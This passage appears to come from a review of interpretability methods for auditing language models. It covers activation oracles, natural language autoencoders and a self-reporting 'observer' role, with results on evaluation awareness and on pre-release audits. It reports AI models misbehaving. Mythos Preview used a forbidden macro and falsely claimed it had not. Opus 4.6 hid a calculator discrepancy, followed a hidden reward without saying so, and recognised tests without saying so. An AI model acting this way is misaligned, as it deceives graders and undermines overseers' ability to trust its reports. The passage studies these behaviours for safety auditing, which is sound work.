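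In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of their paper, Jakkli and colleagues propose two standard checks for future work: testing the oracle on tasks that cannot be solved from recovered text, and running it without activations.

### Whether a model suspects a test

The chain of thought may not be enough to detect evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness was falling.

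Donnelly and colleagues' oracle was poor at predicting when their model would write the symbol § to mark a suspected evaluation. Its AUC was 0.702 on a benchmark designed to study evaluation awareness and 0.562 on conversations with ordinary users.

The value of this test depends on whether the symbol marks a suspicion of being evaluated. Its use does depend on the idea of evaluation. When the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the symbol's frequency on one set of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. When the prompt stated the opposite, the frequency fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

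Without such a statement, however, the model used the symbol mainly for exam-style questions. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had recognised as test questions, but not on those where Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. Auditors worry mostly about the second case, so even an oracle that predicted the symbol well might miss it.

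Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with Natural Language Autoencoders. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The model did not blackmail him and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

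Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when the belief should have changed. They compared evaluations with real use, rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, and steered the model's activations to change its awareness of being evaluated. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the response and had a language model search them for references to an evaluation. This measure changed as predicted in all three experiments, even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test.

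This is useful evidence, but the suspicion in the descriptions may be the verbalizer's rather than the target's. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might recover the scenario from the activations and recognise on its own that it is a test. More realistic wording would then lower the measure even if the target had no suspicion. Steering avoids this problem because it changes the activations directly, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect an added direction, as the oracle did with pirates.

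The measure is also sensitive to rare errors, because one positive description is enough to count a transcript as showing awareness. If 1% of descriptions wrongly suggested an evaluation, and the errors were independent, the measure would wrongly count about 40% of transcripts with no awareness. A positive result for a single transcript is therefore weak evidence, though comparisons between groups of transcripts can still be useful.

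### A model trained to report on itself

An auditor could also train the target to answer questions about its own behaviour, instead of building a decoder. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with Qwen3.6-27B. The method adds a third role, the observer, to the usual roles of user and assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can process the same conversation, but its answers stay out of the assistant's context.

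They trained it on two kinds of question in equal numbers, about 50,000 examples in all:

1. **Future behaviour.** The observer sees a user's prompt and predicts something about the response. The researchers draw five responses from the assistant to establish the answer.
2. **Hidden traits.** The assistant responds under an instruction to adopt a trait, such as the manner of a disappointed museum guide. The researchers then remove the instruction, and the observer answers questions about why the response looks as it does.

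In a later stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. For most of the training, they also kept the assistant's responses close to those of the original model.

The tests covered sycophancy, wrong answers to questions framed as harmful, cheating on programming tasks, false claims (such as that the model is human), and estimates that shift when they affect something the model has preferences about. The oracle used a newer recipe that reads every layer and a window of up to 2,048 tokens, so Bauer and colleagues' criticism of short windows does not apply. The table gives the average AUC over the five tests, without reasoning before the answer.

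| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be more honest in general | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| Original Qwen model reading the transcript as text | 0.793 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The oracle did no better than the original Qwen model reading the same conversation as text. On 400 sycophancy examples, its AUC was 0.638. This figure comes from answer probabilities, so a habit of answering "No" can't explain it. It is closer to Jakkli and colleagues' 0.60 than to Bauer and colleagues' 0.83, although the task was harder in one respect, because the assistant gave its verdicts without written reasoning.

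The observer's advantage seems to depend on sharing the assistant's weights. Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers averaged below 0.7. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models explain their own computations better than unrelated models do.

The oracle did best on one other test, a set of multiple-choice questions about a response the assistant had not yet written. It answered 71% correctly, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. The test suited the oracle because the questions came from the same work as its training recipe, which includes predicting responses. A reader of transcripts also has little information about a response that has not been written.

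Training the observer unexpectedly made the assistant easier for the oracle to read. The oracle's average AUC rose from 0.796 to 0.849, and its score on sycophancy from 0.638 to 0.829. Honesty training had no such effect on the oracle's sycophancy score, though it helped the monitors that read transcripts. The researchers suggest that observer training changes the assistant's internal representations, but their experiments don't establish this.

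If training gave the assistant a harmful goal, the observer could inherit it through their shared weights, a weakness that a separate reader might avoid. The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. They did not test the observer on models with hidden objectives, and the cheating test had only 40 examples. They studied a single model and used only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so the accuracy of the observer's explanations is unknown.

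### Developers' audits before release

Anthropic used Natural Language Autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, and they found such examples when they searched.

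The second case began when automated tests showed Opus 4.6 ignoring the results of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. This was supported by a separate method that traces how internal features contribute to an output.

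The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The tracing method supports their account of where 491 came from, but not their interpretation of the model's intentions.

A more worrying example comes from Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The verbalizer described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. The false statement is visible in the program, but the motive appears only in the verbalizer's descriptions, and the verbalizer could have inferred it from the text.

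To test this kind of reasoning directly, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and steered the model with the result, as they had for the rabbit couplet. The model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of direction. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, though the setting was artificial.

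The language-switching case is the most convincing of the audit cases because the decoder's descriptions led to a prediction about the training data that the researchers could check without the decoder. A case report like this can show that a decoder helps generate hypotheses, but not how often those hypotheses are wrong, which would require counting every lead the auditors followed. In both the language and calculator cases, the odd behaviour was visible before anyone read the activations, so neither shows that a decoder can find a problem nobody had noticed.

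Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents had to find the root cause of the misalignment, which was already known to the researchers. Agents with an autoencoder succeeded more often than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment.
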